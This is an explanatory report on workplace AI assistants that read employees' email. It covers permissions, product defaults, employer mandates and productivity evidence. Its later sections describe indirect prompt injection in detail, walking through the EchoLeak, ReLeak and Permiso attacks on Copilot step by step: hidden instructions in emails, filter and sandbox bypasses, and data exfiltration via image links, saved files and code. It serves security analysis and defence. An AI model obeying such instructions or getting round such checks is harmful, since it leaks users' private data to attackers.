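# Mandatory workplace AI assistants that read employees' email: security, oversight and responsibility

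## What a mailbox assistant is and what it can reach

A mailbox assistant is an AI system that can read a person's work email to answer requests. The user types a question or an instruction in ordinary language, such as "what did the auditors want by Friday?", and gets an answer drawn from the messages in the account. Many of these assistants can also draft, send, move or delete mail. The main products in late 2026 are Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft and Google also run the mail service, while ChatGPT and Claude connect to the mailbox from outside the mail service.

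Some employers let staff choose whether to use a mailbox assistant, and others require them to have or use one. Requiring one matters more than requiring a spelling checker, because a work mailbox holds other people's emails and accepts messages from strangers. For example, a payroll officer at a firm of 500 people might have to use an assistant that can read and send email.

### Model, assistant, connector, agent

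The officer's assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text that takes text as input and produces more text in response. The model works with what it learned in training and the text in its input, so on its own it has no access to anyone's mail.

The assistant is the larger product around the model. It includes the chat window and, behind it, ordinary software that works out what information a request needs, fetches it, and passes it to the model. Connell's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* calls this software the orchestrator.

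A connector is the software link, with its set of permissions, through which the assistant reaches a mailbox or other data. Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, a version of Copilot that carries out multi-step tasks, uses the word only for links to services outside Microsoft 365. Here it also covers Copilot's built-in link to Outlook, which does the same job.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as writing answers. The same product is often both an assistant and an agent. Copilot acts as an assistant when it summarises a thread and as an agent when the user tells it to archive the thread. In *Copilot in Outlook*, Vargas (2026) announced Microsoft's move toward having Copilot act as an agent. One of the new features accepts or declines meeting invitations according to the user's instructions, such as declining anything with "office hours"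 in the title. The user writes the instructions once, and each incoming invitation then triggers an action.

### One request, step by step

When a payroll officer types "summarise this morning's mail", the assistant's software first adds background to the request. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Heinzelmann and Port analysed Shortwave, a commercial email program that adds a chat assistant to a Gmail account. They found that with every request, Shortwave also sent the model the date and time, the user's account, stored notes about the user, and the sender and subject of any thread open on the screen. The date is needed to identify which morning the officer means.

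The assistant then turns the request into a search query like those people type into a mail program, with filters for sender, subject or date. The mail service returns the matching messages, a step called retrieval. According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, the connector returns the full text of the messages it finds, so the model gets more than subject lines.

The software then places the retrieved messages beside the officer's request in the model's input. Microsoft calls this step grounding and the combined text a grounded prompt. Many of the later problems start here, because the model receives one long text that combines the officer's words with those of colleagues, customers and strangers. The software can label each source, but the model has to interpret the labels as text too.

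The model writes the summary and the assistant displays it. The summary may omit messages, and an officer who reads only the summary cannot easily tell. OpenAI warns that a broad search can return incomplete results and suggests splitting a large request into smaller ones that cover shorter periods.

If the officer adds "and tell the printer we have received the invoice", the model also produces a structured command that specifies the tool (send an email), the recipient and the text. The assistant's software then carries out the command through the connector. In many products, it shows the user the draft first.

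An assistant can do all of this without keeping a standing copy of the mailbox. Anthropic says Claude's connector fetches messages when a request needs them, although the retrieved text stays in the saved chat. OpenAI says an ordinary Gmail connection does not automatically create a synced index of the account.

A spam filter falls outside the definition, although it also reads all the mail and some filters now use AI to do so. Nobody gives a spam filter requests, and it only decides whether to deliver a message or hold it back. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2026) describes a filter of this kind, which checks messages before delivery and quarantines the dangerous ones. Spammers can word a message so that the filter makes the wrong decision, but they cannot make it look up a payslip and send it to someone, because it has no tools for doing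 so.

Copilot's "Prioritize my inbox" is harder to classify, but it counts as an assistant. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, the feature reviews each email on arrival, marks it as high, normal or low priority, and gives a reason. It runs unprompted, as a filter does, but the user can specify which topics matter, which amounts to a standing request, and the software responds in words. Gmail's sorting of mail into Primary, Social and Promotions, which Google lists among its "smart features", counts as a filter.

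### Permissions

A connector's permissions determine what it can do. Anthropic's guide for administrators, *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, describes Microsoft's separate permissions for reading, writing, and sending or forwarding mail. The write permission covers creating drafts and moving or labelling messages, so an assistant with that permission alone can compose an email and leave it in the drafts folder, but cannot send it. However, the permission for mailbox settings includes automatic replies, which are also outgoing mail.

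Other connectors combine these powers in one permission. Notebookcheck reports that the permission ChatGPT requests for Gmail covers reading, composing and sending, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash.

Permissions also determine whose mail the assistant can reach. Under delegated access, the assistant acts on behalf of one signed-in user and can open only what that user can. Microsoft says Copilot works this way, and Anthropic says the same of Claude's connector. The alternative is organisation-wide access, in which a program has its own identity and can open every mailbox in the firm, as some archiving and backup software does. Claude's connector does not support this kind of access.

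Delegated access keeps the payroll officer's assistant out of the managing director's private mail, but it offers less protection than it seems to when the user's own access is wide. Many departments share a mailbox, such as a payroll address that several people answer. Claude's connector can search any shared mailbox that the user has the right to open, and ChatGPT's can send from one if the firm's settings allow it. In February 2026 Microsoft stated that Copilot's features in Outlook work only on a user's primary mailbox, but Office 365 IT Pros wrote later that year that Copilot can read items in any shared mailbox open to the user. The two may be describing different parts of the product. It is safer for a firm to plan its security on the assumption that Copilot can read shared mailboxes.

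A permission also does not depend on where the idea for an action came from. If the assistant may send mail for the officer, it may send a message the officer asked for or one the officer never thought of.

The owner of a private Gmail account grants this access alone, by approving a list of permissions on a screen. In a firm, the administrator usually decides first. Claude's Outlook connector needs one-time consent from a senior administrator, and after that, according to Anthropic, other employees sign in without seeing the consent screen. The payroll officer may therefore use the connector for years without seeing its list of permissions. One approval can also allow more than the administrator intended. Anthropic uses the same connector app for more than one product, and approving write permissions for one of them makes write actions available to every user of the remote connector in the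 organisation.

After approving ChatGPT's permission to send email, an administrator must still enable sending, and a further OpenAI setting controls when ChatGPT asks the user first. Copilot and Gemini need fewer of these steps because the company that supplies them already runs the mailbox. Their access depends mostly on the default setting rather than on consent.

### What the main products do by default

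On 10 November 2026, Google began turning on two Gemini features by default for all adult users of Workspace, its office suite (Google, 2026). One puts summaries at the top of long email threads, and the other is a drafting tool. Users and administrators can turn them off. Both features depend on the "smart features" setting, which Google leaves off by default for people in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Employees in Ohio and Lyon may therefore have different defaults under the same contract.

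Gemini also searches Gmail by default when it answers questions elsewhere in Workspace, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*. Turning Gmail off as a source stops these searches, but Gemini can still use a message that the user has open or refers to. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* lists abilities including summarising threads and creating calendar events, but not sending mail.

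According to Microsoft's notice to customers, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, licensed users have been able to draft and send email in Copilot's chat window since early summer 2026. The feature is on by default, and the user presses the send button. Copilot can also archive, delete and move messages and set up inbox rules. It requires confirmation for these actions only when a command affects more than five messages, so, Microsoft notes, it can delete five without confirmation.

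Cowork can send and reply to emails, and forward whole threads with their attachments. It shows a preview and waits for approval, but Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* describes an "Always allow" choice that skips further prompts for similar actions in the same conversation. Users can also schedule requests, such as a summary of unread mail every Friday at three.

Claude's Outlook connector starts as read-only. Once a firm has enabled the write tools, Claude normally asks the user to confirm before it sends anything. But if an administrator sets sending to "Always allow", each user can choose to stop the confirmations. In "Automatically approve" mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. Some write tools that Anthropic had blocked by default for longer-standing customers will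 change to "Needs approval" on or after 9 December 2026, unless an administrator blocks them.

By June 2026, ChatGPT could send email through Gmail, though without attachments, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. On 24 November, Google published a rule requiring AI agents to reach Gmail through Google's own connectors from 1 February 2027. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, reviewed the Gmail connector's tools and found that they can search, read, draft and label email but cannot send, reply or forward. Google has tools for sending but restricts them to partners. Business customers and developers objected that the rule could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. The rule shows that a connector can be useful for most office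 work without the power to send.

### What a mailbox holds, and who can write to it

Alamo (2026) points out in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* that long threads at a small business deal with client invoices, appointments and payroll. The payroll officer's mailbox is more sensitive than most. Employees write to the officer about new bank accounts, sick leave and maternity dates. The mailbox may also hold a grievance the officer was copied into, a settlement agreement, or a court order to deduct money from somebody's wages. Few of the people who wrote these messages had an assistant in mind.

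Online services send login codes and password-reset links by email, so a person who can read a mailbox can often get into the owner's other accounts too. Heinzelmann and Port used an automated message from Google's account service as the sensitive email in their demonstration. Encryption keeps assistants from reading some mail, and Copilot in Outlook cannot open messages protected by the strongest kinds, but ordinary business email rarely has that protection.

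Anyone who knows an employee's email address can add to their mailbox without permission, whereas an outsider cannot normally place a document in a firm's payroll folder. The sender can also include text that the recipient will not see, for instance by making it transparent or one pixel wide. Office 365 IT Pros explain that Microsoft's search system indexes this hidden text along with the rest, and that Copilot can then draw on it when it responds to a request.

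Suppose one of the messages in the officer's inbox this morning appears to come from a supplier. It contains a polite query about an unpaid invoice and, below that, a line hidden from view that asks for employees' bank details. Security researchers call such a line a prompt injection, meaning text placed in material that an AI system reads so that the system will treat it as an instruction. The officer has not opened the message, but the search for this morning's mail returns it with the others, and the hidden line enters the model's input alongside the officer's request. The officer is allowed to look up the bank details and write to suppliers, and the firm has given the assistant permission to do both as well.

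## When a workplace assistant is mandatory, and what the mandate achieves

The payroll officer may have this assistant because nobody at the firm changed a default setting, or because the officer's next promotion depends on using it. People call both arrangements mandatory, but only in the first could the officer simply have switched the assistant off. A mandate, as the word is used here, is an employer's requirement that staff have or use an assistant. It comes in four grades:

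1. The assistant is on by default, and each employee can switch it off.
2. The employer installs the assistant and employees cannot remove it, though nobody checks whether they use it.
3. The employer sets a usage target, such as a number of queries a month.
4. Promotion or employment depends on use, including through performance reviews.

### Real cases on the scale

Google's November 2026 rollout of Gemini features in Gmail belongs in grade 1. Google chose the default, and an employer adopts it by leaving it unchanged. Alamo found that Google offers no switch for the thread summaries alone, so an employee who doesn't want them has to turn off "smart features", which also removes the sorting of mail into tabs and the writing aids in other Workspace programs. An administrator can set the default for those features to on or off, but each employee can override it, so the setting can't force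 the features on anyone or keep them out of the payroll mailbox.

Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists several other mailbox features that Google added in 2026. Gmail Live, which answers spoken questions from the contents of the inbox, is on by default for organisations that have Gemini. AI Inbox, which extracts tasks and deadlines from messages, reached paying business customers in the United States in October with no administrator control. It is the closest of these cases to grade 2, but it fits poorly because the employer lacks control over the feature, while employees can choose whether to open it from a menu. A clear case would be a firm that installed an assistant in everyone's mail program and prevented employees from removing it. Firms have little reason to announce such a setting, so the lack of press reports is weak evidence that it is rare.

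Some companies set targets for AI use. *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes an internet company in Shenzhen that wants AI to generate more than 80% of its programmers' code and marks down the quarterly reviews of those who fall short. Another company requires its designers to make over 40% of each month's images with AI. Some employers count tokens (the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage) or hours logged on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

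In grade 4, the consulting firm Accenture has tied eligibility for promotion to AI use. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's language model work, said publicly that team members who have fewer than 100 AI conversations a day can resign, making a usage target a condition of employment. Shopify and Duolingo announced in 2025 that AI use would count in performance reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*. Three weeks later, after a public backlash, Duolingo's chief executive had to clarify that AI was not replacing its employees.

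Remote, a company that sells human resources services, falls just outside the definition. It gave all 2,000 employees five paid hours to take an AI course, and those who skip it cannot get a satisfactory performance review (Colliander, 2026, *Vd:ns ultimatum till 2 000 anställda*). This penalty matches grade 4, but employees are only required to learn about AI, so they could finish the course and never use an assistant again.

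Seven employers, including the medical-device company discussed below, have a mandate of grade 3 or 4. All seven mandates cover AI use in general or a particular task such as coding or drawing, and none of the published accounts mentions a requirement to give an assistant access to a mailbox. The documented cases that do involve mailbox access are vendors' defaults, which are grade 1. The payroll officer who must use an assistant with access to email is therefore a plausible case but not yet a well-documented one. Even under a general mandate that doesn't mention email, an employee who has to "use AI" will be using a product that can read email if Copilot is the only assistant the firm pays for.

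### What a usage target did at one company

Press reports show that some employees inflate their AI usage figures. At Meta, for instance, programmers ran up their token use to climb a ranking, according to 虎嗅网. Such reports cannot show how common this is. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure it at one company because they had the text and time of every query.

The company, referred to as MedTech Corp, makes medical devices in China. On 1 March 2025 it gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff an assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. Even so, 14.8% of staff had tried it by the end of the month.

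On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all the employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a formal warning, and those who kept missing it paid a 200-yuan fine, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. That was a large rise, but about four in ten had still never sent a query after three months of warnings and fines.

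Most of those who took part stopped as soon as they met the target. Among monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Use was light in the first half of each month and more than doubled in the last few working days. The researchers classed a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had sent that month, or if a language model judged it personal or off-task. The model's judgments agreed closely with those of three human judges on 1,000 queries. By this measure, 31% of queries were low quality. The real share of padding may be higher, since an employee could change one word to avoid an exact repeat.

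In July, after branches complained about the time this took, headquarters cut the target to 100. It announced the cut in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target of 200 in December. The researchers could therefore compare employees working under different targets in the same month.

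The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%, and about 26 of those queries were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell by fewer than three, which was not statistically significant, although the fall was larger and marginally significant when the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. That figure comes from just over 500 people in eight branches, and it held up when the researchers left out any one branch. They cannot say whether salespeople sold more because they had more time, used the assistant better, or avoided the end-of-month rush.

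Gong and colleagues show that the second hundred queries brought the company very little benefit, but their study does not show what introducing a mandate achieves. Every branch received the 200-query target on the same day, so there was no group without a target for comparison, and some of the new users might have started using the assistant anyway.

The paper does not mention email, but a quota for a mailbox assistant could create a further risk. At MedTech, a pointless query mostly wasted time. An employee who pads the count by typing "summarise my inbox" also puts messages from strangers into the model's input each time, which gives any hostile message among them another chance to work.

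Employees who comply with a mandate to use AI can also lose their supervisors' trust. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% when the employee had. The head of one recruiting company has banned AI-written internal messages. Cost is another reason companies are reconsidering the push to use AI, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026).

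### Time saved on email

There is better evidence for the benefits of offering an office assistant than for requiring one. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm recruited volunteers, and a random half of the 7,137 participants got access to Copilot, though nobody had to use it. Microsoft's software logged how participants spent their time for six months, without recording the content of their work. Three of the paper's four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

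Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting a licence cut this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who hardly used the tool. For regular users, defined as those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, the researchers estimated a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%. They attributed the whole saving to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

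A 2026 update of the paper gives a smaller time saving for users. In the second half of the trial, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot spent about two hours (17%) less a week on email, according to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. Across everyone offered a licence, the saving was 1.4 hours (12%), close to the earlier result. The saving for users probably fell because the update counts more people as users. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the same experiment, gives a saving of half an hour a week, but only for reading email.

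Participants with Copilot replied to about as many email threads as before, and about as quickly. They did less email outside working hours, but their time in meetings did not change. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether the replies were any good or whether a summary left out something important. Reading time was also measured differently depending on how people read their mail. An Outlook session started when the user opened an email, so the total may omit time spent reading a summary elsewhere.

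British civil servants reported larger savings in a trial with a weaker design. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 government employees in the last three months of 2024. They estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day across all tasks, and 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. A separate evaluation at the Department for Work and Pensions also found benefits. It acknowledged that it had not allocated licences at random, had relied on what staff reported, and had no measurements from before the trial, as Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes.

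Requiring employees to use an assistant might not produce the same savings. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, which had no target or fines, over 90% of the people with a licence tried Copilot at least once. At MedTech, which had both a target and fines, the figure was 59.1%. The comparison is rough, because the trial's participants had signed up for it and Copilot was built into programs they already used. But it suggests that an employer can get most people to try an assistant without requiring them to.

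Average use of Copilot ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a person's firm predicted use better than their industry or previous work habits did. Training and management may explain the difference, but the study had no data on either. In firms where few people used Copilot, those who did were especially likely to use it in Outlook. If reluctant employees elsewhere behave the same way, they may respond to a general mandate by using the assistant for email first.

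### The security case for a mandate

A firm might also require an assistant for security reasons. This argument assumes that staff will use some assistant whatever the firm does, that the ones they find themselves are riskier than one the firm has vetted, and that requiring the vetted assistant displaces the others. Security specialists call the unapproved tools "shadow AI".

**Staff will use some assistant anyway.** For chatbots, this is true of many people. Dillon and colleagues cite surveys in which 41% of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, and 24% of American workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024. Both figures are probably too low for today. They also combine approved and unapproved use, so they give at most an upper limit on unapproved use at the time. Surveys of workers find more AI use than surveys of firms do, which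 is a better clue because it suggests that people start before their employer has a policy. 虎嗅网 describes programmers at small Chinese companies who buy their own tokens, with heavy users spending up to 1,000 yuan a month.

These figures do not separate people who connect an assistant to their work mailbox from people who ask a chatbot to improve a paragraph. Connecting an assistant is harder because an administrator usually has to approve it first, though an employee can avoid this step by pasting messages into a chatbot or installing an agent that works through the employee's own computer. The premise is also false for some staff. At MedTech, 85% ignored the company's assistant while it was optional. Some of them may have preferred an outside tool, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

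An approved assistant is normally safer than an unapproved one with the same powers, because the firm can choose its permissions, keep records and hold the vendor to a contract. Meta and some other firms have banned staff from using OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. The bans show that these employers took the danger seriously and expected some staff to want the tool.

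Personal chatbots and approved assistants often don't have the same powers, though. Suppose the payroll officer pastes one email into a personal chatbot account. The firm has lost control of that email, which may be a serious breach if it contains someone's bank details. But the chatbot cannot search the rest of the mailbox or send anything from it. The hidden line in the supplier's message could do more harm through an approved assistant that can do both. Vetting reduces some risks, such as a vendor misusing the data, more than it reduces this one.

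**A required assistant displaces the others.** This premise has the least evidence behind it. Gong and colleagues had records only of MedTech's own assistant, so they could not see whether employees gave up outside tools once the target came in. The Copilot trial has the same gap, since participants could also use ChatGPT but the researchers measured only Copilot. An employee who sends the official assistant the same question 40 times to reach a quota may be doing the real work with another tool. A firm could test the premise by introducing a requirement in some branches before others and comparing their traffic to outside AI services.

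### Supplying an assistant and requiring it

Even if all three premises held, they would mostly support supplying an approved assistant. One of the payroll officer's colleagues pastes emails into a personal chatbot because the firm offers nothing else, and would happily switch to a tool the firm paid for, so supplying one is enough. Another has an approved assistant but thinks the outside one is better. A usage target might change this person's habits, or they might keep using the outside assistant and just send 200 queries a month to the approved one as well. Blocking the outside service, as firms have tried to do with OpenClaw, deals with the problem more directly.

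The third colleague uses no AI at all. A mandate changes this person's behaviour the most, and in this case it only weakens security, because there was no shadow AI to displace and an assistant now reads one more mailbox. The employer may still reasonably argue that the time saved is worth it, but the trials that support this productivity argument measured people who were free to ignore the tool.

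Employers have a security reason to prefer one assistant for everyone. The security team has only one product to learn and one set of records to monitor, and when the vendor fixes a flaw, the fix protects the whole firm. Until then, though, every employee's assistant has the same flaw. In a firm of 500, an attacker who finds a message that works against one employee's assistant can send it to everyone, and needs it to work on only one of them.

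A firm can use a single assistant without turning it on in every mailbox. Alamo advises business owners to list the inboxes that handle client money, health information, payroll or legal matters and decide on each one separately. In Google Workspace, only the Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus plans and a few education plans let an administrator turn Gemini off in Gmail for individual departments. On other plans, the payroll officer has to find the setting and turn it off themselves.

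## Instructions hidden in email: what they are and how they work

The supplier's message in the payroll officer's inbox contains a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker wrote for the assistant to follow. The attacker has no account at the firm and cannot type anything into the assistant, but the assistant may follow the instruction as if the officer had written it.

### Why a model may obey a stranger

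Most software keeps commands apart from data. When a new employee enters a surname on a payroll form, the program passes it to the database in a slot reserved for data, and the database stores it without running it as a command. Programmers adopted this practice to prevent SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into such forms. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains why a similar remedy does not work for language models. Software can check a form field against a fixed format, but a request in ordinary language can take any form, and the model treats everything in its input as a possible instruction.

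AI companies train their models to give the user's words more weight than the text of a retrieved message. This makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but it is a learned tendency with exceptions, not a fixed rule like the database's separation of commands and data.

Banning the assistant from following any instructions in emails would also make it less useful. The payroll officer might tell it to "do what the auditors ask for in this morning's message", and it should then follow the auditors' instructions. Whether the assistant should treat a sentence in an email as a command depends on who wrote it and what the user has asked for, and the model has to infer this from the text.

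Researchers call the email version indirect prompt injection, because the instructions reach the model through material the assistant retrieves. In the direct version, the user types the instructions, often to get around the model's rules, which is misuse if an employee does it. An employee who receives a hostile email has done nothing wrong. Reddy and Gujral credit Greshake and colleagues with a 2023 demonstration of the indirect version, in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect version, the only one that matters for a mailbox.

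### Phishing, malware and ordinary bugs

A phishing email, such as a fake message from the bank, works only if an employee believes it and acts on it, so training staff to be suspicious helps. A prompt injection manipulates the assistant instead, and the employee may never see the text.

Malware is a program that does harm when it runs, and it often arrives as an attachment. But a prompt injection can consist entirely of ordinary prose. Reddy and Gujral assume that a spam filter would let such an email through, since it has no attachment and nothing in it looks openly malicious.

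Prompt injection is hard to separate from ordinary software bugs because real attacks tend to use both. A bug is a mistake in particular code, and once a programmer corrects it, the same input no longer causes the fault. When a model follows instructions in a stranger's email, there is no faulty line of code to correct. But the attacker also has to get the data out, often through a bug. By fixing that bug, Microsoft can stop an attack on Copilot and truthfully announce the fix, even though Copilot can still treat text in an email as an instruction.

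### EchoLeak

Researchers at the start-up Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Fortune (2025) described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim doesn't have to open a message or click on anything in it. The victim still has to use the assistant, because the email has no effect until a request brings it into the model's input.

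Reddy and Gujral begin with a threat model, a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. In EchoLeak, the attacker wants confidential information from a firm's messages and files. The attacker cannot use the firm's Copilot and has no help from inside, but can email an employee. That employee's Copilot can read whatever the employee can, and the employee sometimes asks it ordinary work questions.

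The attack begins when the email arrives. Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections, to keep them from reaching the model. Aim's researchers got past it by making the email look like a routine office request addressed to its human recipient rather than to an AI.

Later, the employee asks Copilot about something else. The attacker does not control the question or its timing, but a request to summarise recent mail will retrieve almost any email that has just arrived. Once the attacker's email is in the model's input, Copilot treats the attacker's text as part of its task and picks out sensitive details from the material available to it.

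The attacker next has to get the details out of the firm, which security specialists call exfiltration. This requires an outbound channel, meaning any route by which the assistant can send data outside. Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, so the researchers got it to write a link to a server they controlled, with the confidential details added to the end of the address. Any program that requests that address sends the details to the server.

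Microsoft's filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but only if they were written in the usual notation. The researchers got links past the filter by using a less common notation, which puts the address on a separate line.

At this point the employee would still have had to click the link. Browsers load images without a click, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image. Copilot's page allowed images only from approved domains, which included Microsoft Teams but not the attacker's server. However, one Teams service would fetch any address passed to it. The browser therefore requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, which received the confidential details as part of the address.

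The employee would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image. The researchers had also worded the email so that Copilot would not cite it, which left nothing on the screen linking the answer to the attacker.

Of the three safeguards that failed, only the classifier addressed the model's inability to reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from those hidden in an email. The link filter and the list of approved domains were conventional software with common kinds of security gaps.

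Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products, in which data leave when the user clicks a link. Willison called the underlying conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A mailbox assistant meets the first two conditions as soon as a firm connects it, because it reads private mail and strangers can write to the mailbox. The same combination enabled ShadowLeak, a later attack on ChatGPT. Products differ mostly in the channels through which data can be sent out.

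### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, Aim's research team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026) presents them in *ReLeak* as successors to EchoLeak. Each attack starts with an email that the employee never opens. A later, unrelated request leads Copilot to retrieve the email, and the attacks then differ in how they get the data out.

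In one attack, Copilot again put confidential details into an image address in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's search service, Bing, passed the request on to the attacker's server, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Researchers at the security company Varonis had already used Bing this way in an attack called SearchLeak, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, but their victim had to click a link first.

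Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the firm's online storage. The researchers got it to save a document containing a link with confidential details in the address. Microsoft's servers then requested the link while processing the new file in the background. In Cato's tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, and the employee did not have to open the document, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. Even if the employee had noticed something odd, closing the chat would not have stopped it.

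The remaining attack, the most direct, used Copilot's code interpreter, a tool that runs short programs for tasks such as calculations in an isolated environment. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave this environment. The researchers bypassed the isolation, and code that Copilot ran sent the data straight to an outside server. The flaw's severity rating was raised from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10.

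*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft closed the code interpreter route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) lists the same dates without matching them to the attacks. Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the quickest fix took about four to seven weeks and the slowest about 12 to 16. Customers had nothing to install and no way to speed up the fixes, and they had little chance of knowing about the problem until Cato published its findings. Cato knew of no real attacks using any of the three routes.

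Copilot had more tools in 2026 than when Aim tested it. Its ability to create files and run code was useful, but each feature gave attackers another outbound channel to try. Microsoft had changed its defences after EchoLeak, but the new defences blocked none of the three attacks, and Copilot still treated text from an untrusted email as part of its task. Cato concluded, in a line Faisal quotes, that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, but three successful attacks in one summer support its view.

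Antipov reports that the researchers had also changed their methods, directing AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests accordingly. Criminals with access to capable models could search for weaknesses in the same way.

### Hard cases

The finance director emails the payroll officer to ask for April's overtime totals by noon. This is a genuine request rather than a prompt injection, because the director wrote it for the officer to read and act on. If the officer asks only for a summary of the morning's mail and the assistant sends the totals, it has made the same mistake as Copilot did in EchoLeak, but without an attacker. A genuine request differs from an injection in the sender's purpose, which may not show in the wording. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Cato's researchers also succeeded with instructions that resembled legitimate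 requests. A filter strict enough to block every such email would also block much of the firm's legitimate email.

**An insider and an outsider.** A warehouse supervisor who wants to know what colleagues earn sends the officer the same hidden line that the fake supplier sent. Both emails contain a prompt injection, since the definition does not depend on the sender, but they call for different threat models. The supervisor's own assistant cannot open the salary files, but the officer's can. The supervisor's email comes from a colleague's address, so a rule that keeps outside mail away from the model would not catch it. The supervisor also may not need a way to send data outside the firm, because an internal reply would deliver the figures. The firm can identify and dismiss the supervisor, but an outsider who takes over the supervisor's account gets the same advantages without that risk.

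A travel agency adds a line in plain black type to its confirmations, asking any AI assistant that reads the message to put the booking in the calendar. This is also a prompt injection. Hiding text makes people less likely to notice it, but the model receives visible and hidden words alike. The recipient may even welcome the agency's line, because "prompt injection" describes how an instruction works, not whether it does harm. But an assistant that obeys the travel agency's line cannot be relied on to ignore the fake supplier's instructions.

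Text in an email can make an assistant include an attacker's sentence in its summary, even if no data leave and the assistant sends nothing. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, reports tests of this kind on Copilot. At the end of an email, Permiso added text telling Copilot to finish its summary with a particular message. It then requested summaries through the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot inside Teams.

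When the email contained little besides the added text, Copilot detected it and refused to summarise. Permiso then made the email longer and more realistic. Outlook's Summarize button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes let fragments of the added text through. The chat pane was usually more cautious, though it complied in some email programs. Teams was the most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's message at the end. An employee would have had little reason to expect Copilot to behave differently in these three places. Permiso does not say how many attempts it made, so its tests show that the attack was possible in each place but not how often it would work.

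This is a prompt injection because Copilot followed a direction about what to write. By contrast, if an email falsely says that the director has approved an invoice and the assistant repeats the claim in a summary, the sender has lied but the assistant has reported the email accurately.

Permiso also showed how a distorted summary can lead to data theft. It had Copilot end a summary with a phishing message, made up of a fake security alert and a link. The message appeared in the assistant's own panel, which Permiso argues people trust more than the body of an email, though it did not test this on users. In a further test, Copilot looked up recent Teams messages and built their contents into the link, so a click would have sent them to the attacker. The employee had to ask for the summary and then click, so this was not a zero-click attack. Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on 11 March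 2026. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the flaw with a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

### How often attacks succeed

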